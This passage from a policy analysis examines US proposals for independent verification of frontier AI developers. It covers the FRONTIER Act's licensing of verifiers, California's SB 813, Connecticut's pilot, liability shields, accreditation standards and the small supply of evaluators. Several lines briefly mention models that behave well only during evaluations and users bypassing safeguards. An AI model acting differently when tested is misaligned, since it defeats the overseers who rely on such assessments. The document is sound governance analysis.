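- making a material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report.

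The list also includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general receive reports, although that subsection requires nothing of developers. Failing to carry out a recommended correction is not on the list. Marlow retained an IVO, opened its records, replied by 15 October and published the report on time, so it would owe nothing. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply with section 5, but Marlow has already complied.

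A lawyer for the government could find some support for a wider reading, in which the developer must carry out the recommendations. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations", and the developer's reply has to describe what it is doing "to implement" the recommendations. Both phrases suggest that the drafters expected developers to make the corrections. But the text only requires the developer to describe its actions, and a developer could truthfully say it is taking none. The licensing rules also support the narrower reading. An IVO whose client falls below the acceptable level can keep its licence if it recommended adequate corrections and the client failed to make them. The drafters evidently foresaw that some developers would refuse, and they protected the IVO without penalising the developer.

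Section 3(c)(4) is more ambiguous. It requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This most naturally refers to correcting an IVO's own failings, because only IVOs hold licences and the clause is in a list of rules for overseeing them. An Under Secretary might try to use it to order changes at a developer, but the developer would have a strong argument that Congress had not granted that power.

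There are indirect ways to apply pressure. If Marlow wrote a 40% threshold into its safety plan, section 4(a) would require it to comply or face daily fines. The Under Secretary could also tighten the minimum requirements for every developer's plan, which might eventually rule out a threshold like Marlow's. Falsely promising a correction in a post-assessment report would be riskier than refusing to make one, because the false promise could bring a fine. Publishing the recommendation might also embarrass Marlow, although the public might not learn that the company had refused it.

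Fathom, which has promoted independent verification across the country and supports the bill, sees the same weakness. It wants the government to have a fuller range of tools to act "upstream", so that officials can push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted Congress to clarify some auditing provisions.

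King defends the lighter approach, arguing that specialists can judge a company's practices better than Congress can write rules for them. He thinks government should set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would remain free to adapt their plans as the technology changed. He compares the compliance audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the IVO's work to judging whether the argument is sound. The comparison is apt, except that a professor can presumably fail a student, while the IVO may have no equivalent power over a developer.

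The disagreement is about the period between the discovery of a weakness and an emergency. An IVO might find, for example, that a capable foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights, and that fixing the problem would take nine months of work on the company's data centres. If the company delayed until a theft looked likely, an emergency order could stop it from using the model, but the fix would still take nine months. Publicity and professional reputation might persuade most companies to start in time, but the bill gives officials very little power to compel one that doesn't.

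The Secretary's emergency power may be wider than Fathom and King assume. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A Secretary using that reading could threaten an order over the data centres much earlier. However, the referral rule treats failing the legal test and posing an imminent risk as separate conditions, and a court would probably expect "imminent" to narrow the kind of risk that qualifies. A cautious Secretary is unlikely to rely on the literal reading in a dispute about a test threshold.

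Making every recommendation binding would go too far the other way, because a private organisation could then impose costly changes on a company without any official agreeing they were necessary. A middle course would let the Under Secretary review a disputed recommendation and order the developer either to adopt it or to show that another measure would reduce the risk as much. Under the timetable, the Under Secretary already has what such a review would need by day 30: the recommendation, a report of the company's response and the IVO's opinion of that response.

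### How the June draft differed

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, alongside a joint article in Bloomberg Law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft covered education, the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier safety. The sponsors later split it up, and the FRONTIER Act took over the part on frontier safety.

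The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had an almost identical legal test but a different system for applying it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes reviews by licensed auditors every six months and an expiry date three years away. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that CAISI would have overseen the system, with $100 million a year for three years.

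| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| What the IVO checks | Compliance and adequacy together | Mainly adequacy; a separate auditor checks compliance |
| Federal overseer | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
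| Funding | $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | None provided |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Expiry | After three years unless Congress renews it | None |

The July bill also added cyber weapons to the weapons that count towards catastrophic risk, and narrowed the set of state laws it would displace. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

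The Canary Institute also welcomed most of the changes, but regretted the loss of the whistleblower protections. An employee could still report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary confidentially, but if the company found out, the bill wouldn't stop it from firing them. Losing these protections could also weaken the assessments, because an IVO that interviews staff needs them to be willing to say where the records are misleading.

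### The bill's prospects after the November elections

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces of the original package could be combined for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Crowell & Moring reported that the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. But on 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

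Her version would leave stricter state laws in force and expand the reporting of safety incidents. Developers would also face new duties, covering both disclosure and audits, on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop more advanced AI while people do less and less of the work. These requirements would give auditors a more specific task than the July text, which in this area mentions only internal use in general.

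Once the bill lapses in January, a new version would have to start again in committees with Democratic chairs. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That would be enough to pass the bill in the House without Republican votes, but Senate Democrats would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Losing Obernolte would therefore matter, even though his party will no longer control the House.

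The Democratic majority may not choose this bill. In June Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats won the House, their party's AI framework would probably become the basis for federal legislation. Hendrix reported that the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Much of the opposition at the time concerned state laws, and Trahan seems to have revised the bill to address it.

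Several competing proposals would give the government a more direct role. Crowell & Moring describe Senator Mark Warner's plan for a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a proposal by Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and is an incoming member of the House, supports independently verified safety standards with fines for companies that violate them. His proposal comes closest to filling the gap that Fathom identified. Lau and colleagues list changes to the FRONTIER Act, but none of them would make an IVO's recommendations binding.

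## Voluntary verification and protection from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for a few very large companies. Another approach leaves the choice to developers and rewards those who take part, usually with some protection in lawsuits. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private verifiers. The verifiers work out how to test for those outcomes and compete for developers' business. A developer whose product passes receives a certificate and the legal benefit.

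### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes Hadfield's version as compulsory, with developers required to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable for safety. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

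The proposals share King's view that specialists can judge AI developers better than legislators can, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They add that competition would push private verifiers to improve their tests.

Under Fathom's model, one party builds the product, another tests it and a third sets the standard. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance as the rewards for developers. It proposes a voluntary system only for harm to people and property. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. It concedes that competition between verifiers suits the voluntary system better than the compulsory one.

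There is good reason to treat catastrophes differently, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. A developer has little reason to fear a larger lawsuit, or to want protection from one, if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway.

### How SB 813 changed

Senator McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, then replaced the entire text a month later. The new version, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), would have the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Their work would include "certification of developers' exercise of heightened care". Each organisation would write its own plan for auditing developers and reducing risk, which the attorney general could not modify.

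Certification would have been an affirmative defence, meaning a defendant would win by proving it, even if the plaintiff's case was otherwise sound. The defence would have covered claims for personal injury and property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, called this "near total immunity". It pointed out that both the developer of a certified product and companies using it could claim the defence. A taxi company could notice serious faults in its certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed.

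McNerney agreed to narrow the protection, and later amendments removed most of what was left.

| Version | What the amendments removed | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | The affirmative defence, including for companies using a certified product; certification of developers themselves | A rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care; certification of specific models and applications; state rules on certifiers' plans and conflicts of interest |
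| 5 January 2026 | The presumption; the attorney general's power to designate certifiers | A state commission to designate certifiers, now called IVOs |
| 16 June 2026 | Certification by IVOs; their individual plans; the three-year limit on designation | Two tiers of state standards for auditors to apply: minimum compliance and advanced safety |
| Changes agreed for the 1 July 2026 hearing | The governor's power to appoint the commission's civil society and labour members | Appointments by legislative leaders; a clause on the use of audits in lawsuits |
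| Final amendments, summer 2026 | The commission; both tiers of standards; the condition that AB 1405 also pass | Designation by the Government Operations Agency; a statement that developers need not hire an IVO |

The definition of an IVO changed along with its job. In January 2026 it was "a private entity, nonprofit organization, academic consortium, or multistakeholder partnership" that the commission had designated. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), it was an auditor with expertise in judging whether AI systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements". The final amendments dropped that test. They also briefly defined an IVO as financially independent of the company it assesses, then replaced this with a rule allowing it to accept market-rate fees that do not depend on its findings.

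In the signed law, available from CalMatters, an IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". It must also have shown that it can identify the metrics and methods that such an assessment depends on. A covered AI audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, so every IVO should be conducting them, yet section 8898.4(a)(4) lets an IVO "register" without auditing compliance with state law. The word "register" remains from an earlier version of the bill, although the final amendments replaced registration with designation.

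Section 8898.4(b) contains all that remains of the original legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This applies even if the auditor was not an IVO or the system did not pass.

Developers may find it hard to show that an audit qualifies. The commission would have written and published standards for AI systems, but the agency only has to identify existing ones while it develops criteria for choosing IVOs. A company could commission a thorough audit and still have to argue about whether the state had identified the standard its auditor used. The law also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

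The AI Frontiers essay's statement that SB 813 "failed this session" applies only to the 2025 version, which BillTrack50 shows stalled in committee on 23 May 2025. The essay describes a shield from tort liability, meaning legal responsibility for injuring others, for developers that meet the standards of an organisation accredited by the attorney general. McNerney removed both the liability protection and the attorney general's role in January 2026. The Assembly passed the revised bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes without opposition. The essay probably appeared shortly before these final votes on 30 August, since it mentions the FRONTIER Act's introduction in July 2026.

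### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Virginia and Connecticut acted before California. Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed SB 384 and HB 797 in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). The bills direct the state's Technology and Science Commission to study independent verification. Neither source describes any benefit for verified products.

Connecticut went further, with a voluntary pilot lasting several years. Its legislature passed the pilot twice, first in SB 5, the state's broad AI bill, and then in section 47 of HB 5222 on 6 May. AI Frontiers confirms that SB 5 became law. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI products against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether the state should make it permanent and recognise verification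 from other states.

Companies that pass receive what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. AI Frontiers says the certificate helps companies in court without entirely shielding them. Both descriptions could mean either that a jury may hear about the certificate or, more strongly, that the court presumes the company was careful, a difference that could decide a close case.

Connecticut's law undercuts the claim by McNerney's office and Fathom that California's framework was the first of its kind, unless temporary pilots are excluded.

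### One lawsuit with and without protection

Suppose a company called Marlow Systems builds an appointment-booking assistant and sells it to a hospital. A patient writes that he has chest pain, and the assistant offers him a routine appointment in three weeks. He dies of a heart attack two days later. His family sues Marlow for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and obtains a log of pre-launch tests in which the assistant treated 4 of 50 urgent messages as routine. Marlow had released it without fixing the problem. A private certifier had approved the assistant after testing it on a different set of messages.

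Without special protection, the family has to prove that Marlow was careless and that this caused the death. The jury sees the log and hears from experts. Marlow can argue that passing an outside test shows it took care, and the jury decides how much weight to give that.

Under the March 2025 text, if the state had designated the certifier, Marlow would only have to prove that the assistant had a valid certificate when the patient was injured. The log wouldn't defeat this defence, because it shows that Marlow knowingly took a risk but not that it intended to hurt anyone. The hospital could use the same defence, so the family would probably recover nothing from either, even if the attorney general later revoked the certifier's designation.

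Under the May 2025 text, the court would start by presuming that Marlow took reasonable care. Earlier wording from the Senate Judiciary Committee would let the family overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The log would probably be enough, and the trial would then continue much as it would have without the certificate. The family already had to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have made little difference to it. A family without access to Marlow's records would be in a much worse position. The hospital would have no such presumption, because this version protected only developers.

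Under the signed California law, the private certificate has no special status. If Marlow had also commissioned an audit of its internal controls under a standard the state had identified, the jury could weigh that audit against the log. The audit might help the family, because an auditor's written warning that Marlow had no procedure for fixing failed tests would be strong evidence that the company knew about the weakness.

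### The argument for legal protection

The case for rewarding verification with legal protection rests on three claims: developers won't volunteer without a reward, courts are poorly equipped to judge AI safety, and competing verifiers will keep standards up to date.

The claim about rewards is plausible, because a developer that volunteers pays for tests its rivals can skip and may create a written record of its weaknesses. When McNerney removed the presumption in January 2026, the trade association TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 813* (2026). But TechNet had also opposed the version with legal protection, so the complaint doesn't show that a bigger reward would have gained its support.

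The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that a certificate might be worth having even without legal protection, because business customers, consumers and government purchasers would trust it. California's law will test this, because it offers so little help in court. If developers still hire IVOs once the state starts designating them, the promise of protection was probably unnecessary. In 2025, a coalition of consumer and children's groups said the state could require developers to accept oversight instead of rewarding them for volunteering.

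There is a deeper problem with using protection from lawsuits as the reward, because the threat of being sued is itself a reason to make products safe. Suppose a fault in a product injures five people a year, each with losses of $2 million, and victims win half their cases. The developer can expect to pay $5 million a year:

5 × $2 million × 0.5 = $5 million

If the repair costs $3 million, it saves the developer money within a year. An affirmative defence would reduce the expected payments to zero, leaving the developer no direct financial reason to fix the fault. A presumption would have a smaller effect. If it reduced victims' success rate to 40%, the expected payments would be $4 million and the repair would still pay for itself within the year. If it reduced the rate to 25%, the expected payments would be $2.5 million, too little for the repair to pay for itself in that time.

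Fathom recognises the value of lawsuits, arguing in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that a legal framework for deciding who is responsible for harm "is what gives any oversight regime its teeth".

The claim about courts is weaker. Judges and juries rarely know how to test an AI model, but they can rely on expert witnesses, as they do in medical negligence cases. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, told the Judiciary Committee that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A company can argue that it satisfied its duty of care by meeting a verifier's standards, if those standards are good, and the clause in the signed law does little more than confirm this.

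A certificate may also cover a different issue from the one the court must decide. Marlow's certifier judged how the assistant performed on the certifier's own test messages. The lawsuit is about what Marlow did after its staff found a fault that the certifier may never have known about.

Protection would still let developers know in advance which precautions are enough, which courts cannot easily do. Otherwise, a company finds out only after somebody has been hurt, and another jury might reach a different conclusion. The need for advance notice is a reason to publish clear standards and let companies cite them in court, but a much weaker reason to stop a jury from looking at the test log.

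The remaining claim, that private verifiers can keep standards up to date, has more support. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that technical requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before they took effect. A verifier can change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, but it can also make them easier if a client complains. The March 2025 bill said private certification would produce a "race to the top", while the Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a race to the bottom, with certifiers lowering their standards to win business.

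Legal protection makes a race to the bottom among verifiers more likely. If one designated verifier spent six months on an assessment and failed a third of the products it saw, while another took three weeks and passed nearly all of them, a hospital buying software might learn to distrust the second verifier's certificates. But a court applying the March 2025 text would have had to give both certificates the same effect, so a developer mainly interested in protection would have had a strong reason to choose the easier test. Patients would have borne the extra risk without any say in the choice, and would have lost the right to compensation when the test missed something.

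The state could try to prevent this by licensing only rigorous verifiers and removing those that become lax. The March 2025 text let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified product caused significant harm or the certifier systematically failed to follow its plan. But revocation would come too late for the people already injured, because the defence depended on whether the product had a certificate at the time. The attorney general also had to designate at least one certifier, and Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. With so few, removing one could leave developers without a certifier. It would also reduce the competition that was supposed to keep standards current.

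These objections are decisive against the March 2025 defence. They are weaker against a presumption that an injured person can overcome with evidence, and very weak against California's final law, which leaves the decision to the jury. Their strength against Connecticut's pilot is somewhere in between, depending on how much weight its courts give a certificate.

More limited protection could meet some of the objections. A state could withdraw protection from any developer that hid information from its verifier or released a product with a serious fault it already knew about. Marlow would then lose its protection because of the test log, while a developer that had disclosed everything and fixed what it found would keep some benefit from volunteering. Developers could still choose a lenient verifier unless somebody else made the choice.

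## Who may act as a verifier: licensing, accreditation and capacity

A government can make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient verifier by controlling who may carry out verification. The FRONTIER Act would require independent verification organisations to obtain a licence before starting work. Illinois lets a developer hire any auditor it considers competent, and the state can object only afterwards.

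### Licence, designation, registration and accreditation

A licence is permission that a body must have before it acts, as a doctor must before treating patients. Designation is official recognition that a body is qualified, but others may still offer similar services without it. Registration puts a body on a public list, which by itself proves little about its competence. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a verifier is competent and impartial, usually given by an organisation that checks verifiers in many industries, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States.

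| Verifier | Official standing | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Licence | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act | None | Nobody |
| IVO under California SB 813 | Designation | Government Operations Agency |
| AI auditor under California AB 1405 | Registration | State of California |
| IVO in Connecticut's pilot | Approval, for up to five bodies | Department of Consumer Protection |
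| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | None | Nobody |

The federal licence would cover only the IVO role that the bill creates. An unlicensed laboratory could keep testing models for OpenAI or Anthropic, but hiring it would not satisfy a developer's duty to retain an IVO.

Official recognition of AI evaluators is recent. In February 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Developers could volunteer for tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. An IVO's job would be much broader and would include judging how a company is run.

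### What a federal applicant must show

The bill's full text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), sets out the licensing system in section 3(c). An applicant would have to file a plan explaining:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
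- how it would recommend corrections and check whether the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies changed;
- which subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of those subcontractors.

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed achieved acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend a correction but the July text appears to let the developer refuse it. The Under Secretary would presumably ask whether the plan would be adequate if the developer followed the IVO's advice.

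The Department of Commerce would also need people who could judge the quality of plans. An earlier version of California's SB 813 raised a similar problem in 2026 by giving a commission of seven the job of setting standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. The federal bill addresses this with panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise on granting and revoking licences. For example, a panel of virologists could examine an applicant's biology tests. But the bill provides no money for the panels or for the officials who would rely on them.

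Subcontracting would let small specialist groups take part without their own licences. They would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the IVO that hired them. It is less clear whether they would share its legal protection. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the IVO, which may extend the immunity to the subcontractor, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. This uncertainty might make a small group, such as a ten-person biosecurity laboratory, hesitate to take the work.

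### Grounds for losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
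- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to comply with its duties under section 5.

The fourth ground can apply even if no accident has occurred. The Under Secretary might order an extra assessment to check the IVO's findings and discover that the model fails the legal test. Since competent experts can differ a hundredfold about the chance of an epidemic, a second IVO might fail a model that the first had passed, even if both had worked equally carefully. The Under Secretary would then have to decide whether the first IVO had missed something or had made a reasonable estimate that the second disputed.

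An IVO would have a defence if it could show that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make that correction rather than from any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

The hypothetical Marlow Systems refused to lower its 60% threshold on a biology test after its IVO told it to. If the threshold alone caused the model to fail, the IVO would keep its licence. But if the model also failed because users could bypass its safeguards with a trick that the IVO's tests had missed, the IVO would probably lose its licence. It was right about the threshold, but its own methods had contributed to the failure.

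This rule gives an IVO a reason to report weaknesses, since failing to do so could put it out of business. It could also encourage defensive reporting, because an IVO would be safest listing every weakness it could think of and recommending a correction for each. Officials would then find it harder to pick out the few that mattered. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by seriousness.

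The sixth ground has no exception for minor breaches. Read literally, it would take away the licence of an IVO that delivered its opinion on the eighth day instead of the seventh, because the IVO would have failed to comply with section 5. The Under Secretary could probably soften this when writing the rules, because section 3(c) also calls for provisions on when corrective action or loss of a licence should follow. Section 5 contains no fines for IVOs, even those that knowingly mislead the government, so the threat of losing the licence would be the main deterrent against dishonesty. Revocation would not remove the immunity for earlier work, because that immunity depends on whether the IVO had a licence at the time of the assessment.

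Revocation could also hurt the IVO's clients. Section 5 gives a developer no grace period to replace an IVO that loses its licence, so the developer could be in breach the next day. The U.S. Attorney General could choose not to sue while the developer looked for another IVO, but the developer would have no right to the extra time.

### California's criteria and the Illinois test

California's criteria leave officials more discretion. SB 813, in the signed text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy, requires the Government Operations Agency to consider at least:

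- whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods for doing so;
- whether it employs or can call on people with enough technical expertise;
- how it manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses.

The agency must consider these points, but the law sets no minimum score for any of them. An applicant must also submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims.

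Suspension works in much the same way. The agency's procedures must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. They must also consider lapses in cybersecurity, which could be serious if an IVO held notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards. No finding leads automatically to suspension. Approving a model that later proves unsafe is not a separate ground, though a pattern of such mistakes would presumably count as evidence of incompetence.

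The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. If the agency designated one in March 2028, that IVO's first annual report on its methods and funding would be due in March 2029 at the earliest. In the meantime, the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, and report their findings to the legislature.

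CIO Dive describes AB 1405's standards for registered auditors as matching existing AI safety laws. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the publication that businesses could more easily see which assessors were available, and called the two laws a first step towards requiring more audits. A hospital could use the registry to find auditors, but it would still have to judge which of them understood medical software. An IVO designation would give it more information, because the agency would have examined the applicant's methods.

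Illinois's only test for auditors is "demonstrated competence", and the state does not list or designate them. James and Chase Malackowski, the founders of an AI assurance company, pointed out in The Korea Times that no board admits these auditors or disciplines bad ones. They have a commercial interest in a larger profession, but their description of the law is accurate. If a developer hired an unqualified auditor, the attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to obtain the audit the Act requires, but by then the poor audit would have taken place and the state would have lost a year.

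### What accreditation would add

Accreditation could give Illinois, or any of the other schemes, a regular check on verifiers without a new government department. An accreditation body examines a verifier's procedures, staff and files, and watches staff carry out real assessments. It repeats these checks at intervals and can withdraw its approval. None of the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, SB 813 or the Illinois Act requires accreditation. However, SB 813 calls for the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, so an accredited applicant might find it easier to qualify in California.

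Accreditation bodies generally work from standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Several could apply to AI:

- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine something and decide whether it meets specific requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.
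- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work.
- ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including requirements for what their auditors must know about AI. These bodies check an organisation against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

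ISO/IEC 42006 would be most useful for a compliance audit, because auditors who work under it already check whether an organisation follows its own policies. An adequacy assessment is closer to inspection, since the IVO has to apply a general requirement, that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and much of that work is professional judgement.

These standards do not require most of the expertise needed to assess catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Marlow could obtain a certificate with its 60% threshold in place. An auditor would check that the company had a documented way of setting and reviewing its risk criteria, but would not need to know whether a score of 52% meant that the model could help somebody grow a pathogen. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require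 auditors to be able to test for that capability, judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights, or recognise a model that behaves well only during evaluations.

An accreditation body could add these skills to its requirements, but it would need a defined task to test verifiers on. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed one starting point. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's framework has 47 co-authors and defines four levels of assurance. An accreditation body could confirm that a verifier was equipped to work at a given level, but this would not settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

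### The present supply of verifiers

Only a few small groups could do this verification. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) describes a handful of organisations, mostly nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and Transluce. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

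METR tests whether advanced models can do dangerous things and reviews developers' own risk reports. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and now has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding has grown much faster. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years.

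The number of assessments still lags behind the funding. METR lists five pieces of partnership work between January and late August 2026, one of which reviewed only the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and development. If five companies needed IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, they would require at least ten regular reports a year, each covering the safety plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards. If each company required 20 full-time assessors, a purely illustrative figure, the IVOs would need 100 specialists, more than twice METR's whole staff. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, so to act as an IVO it would have to cover the cost from donations or change its policy.

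Vals AI, a for-profit company, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year, CNBC reports. It raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million, and says its revenue is eight times its 2025 total, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. This is good evidence that customers will pay for independent measurement. But Vals AI mostly measures how well models perform professional tasks, and a company that can rank models on legal or financial work may have no experience judging whether a safety plan would prevent a biological attack.

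Larger firms could expand more quickly. Anthropic has arranged for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to work inside the company, testing safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. Accenture is a consultancy, although CNBC groups it with "larger accounting and auditing firms", so the arrangement is little evidence of whether the big accounting firms want to sign AI safety audits. The Malackowskis expect those firms to hire the technical experts they lack, but think the harder part will be fitting that expertise into an audit method that satisfies existing professional rules.

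They see the opposite weakness in evaluation laboratories, which have technical skill but little experience of formal compliance audits. They also argue that research relationships with developers would disqualify many laboratories from acting as verifiers in Illinois. That claim is too strong, because the Act bars a shared financial interest, and an unpaid research project isn't obviously one. The most practical answer might be a joint team, in which an accounting firm checks the records and signs the report while a laboratory tests whether the records describe the model's behaviour correctly.

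### Whether a mandate would create auditors

Trade associations have argued that compulsory audits are premature. In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the AI auditing system was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee concluded from the same facts that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could conduct audits and how to hold auditors accountable. AB 1405 was meant to supply part of that framework, so the associations' argument is stronger against requiring audits immediately than against the bill itself.

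Supporters of a mandate reply that auditors won't appear until somebody has to hire them. An accounting firm has little reason to train 30 people for a service that developers can refuse to buy. In Illinois, the audit duty starts almost 18 months after the governor's signature, and every large developer knows that it will need an auditor. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal law, which the Assembly committee quotes, would require independent evaluation within six months of enactment, but would have government publish standards for evaluators and help new organisations get started.

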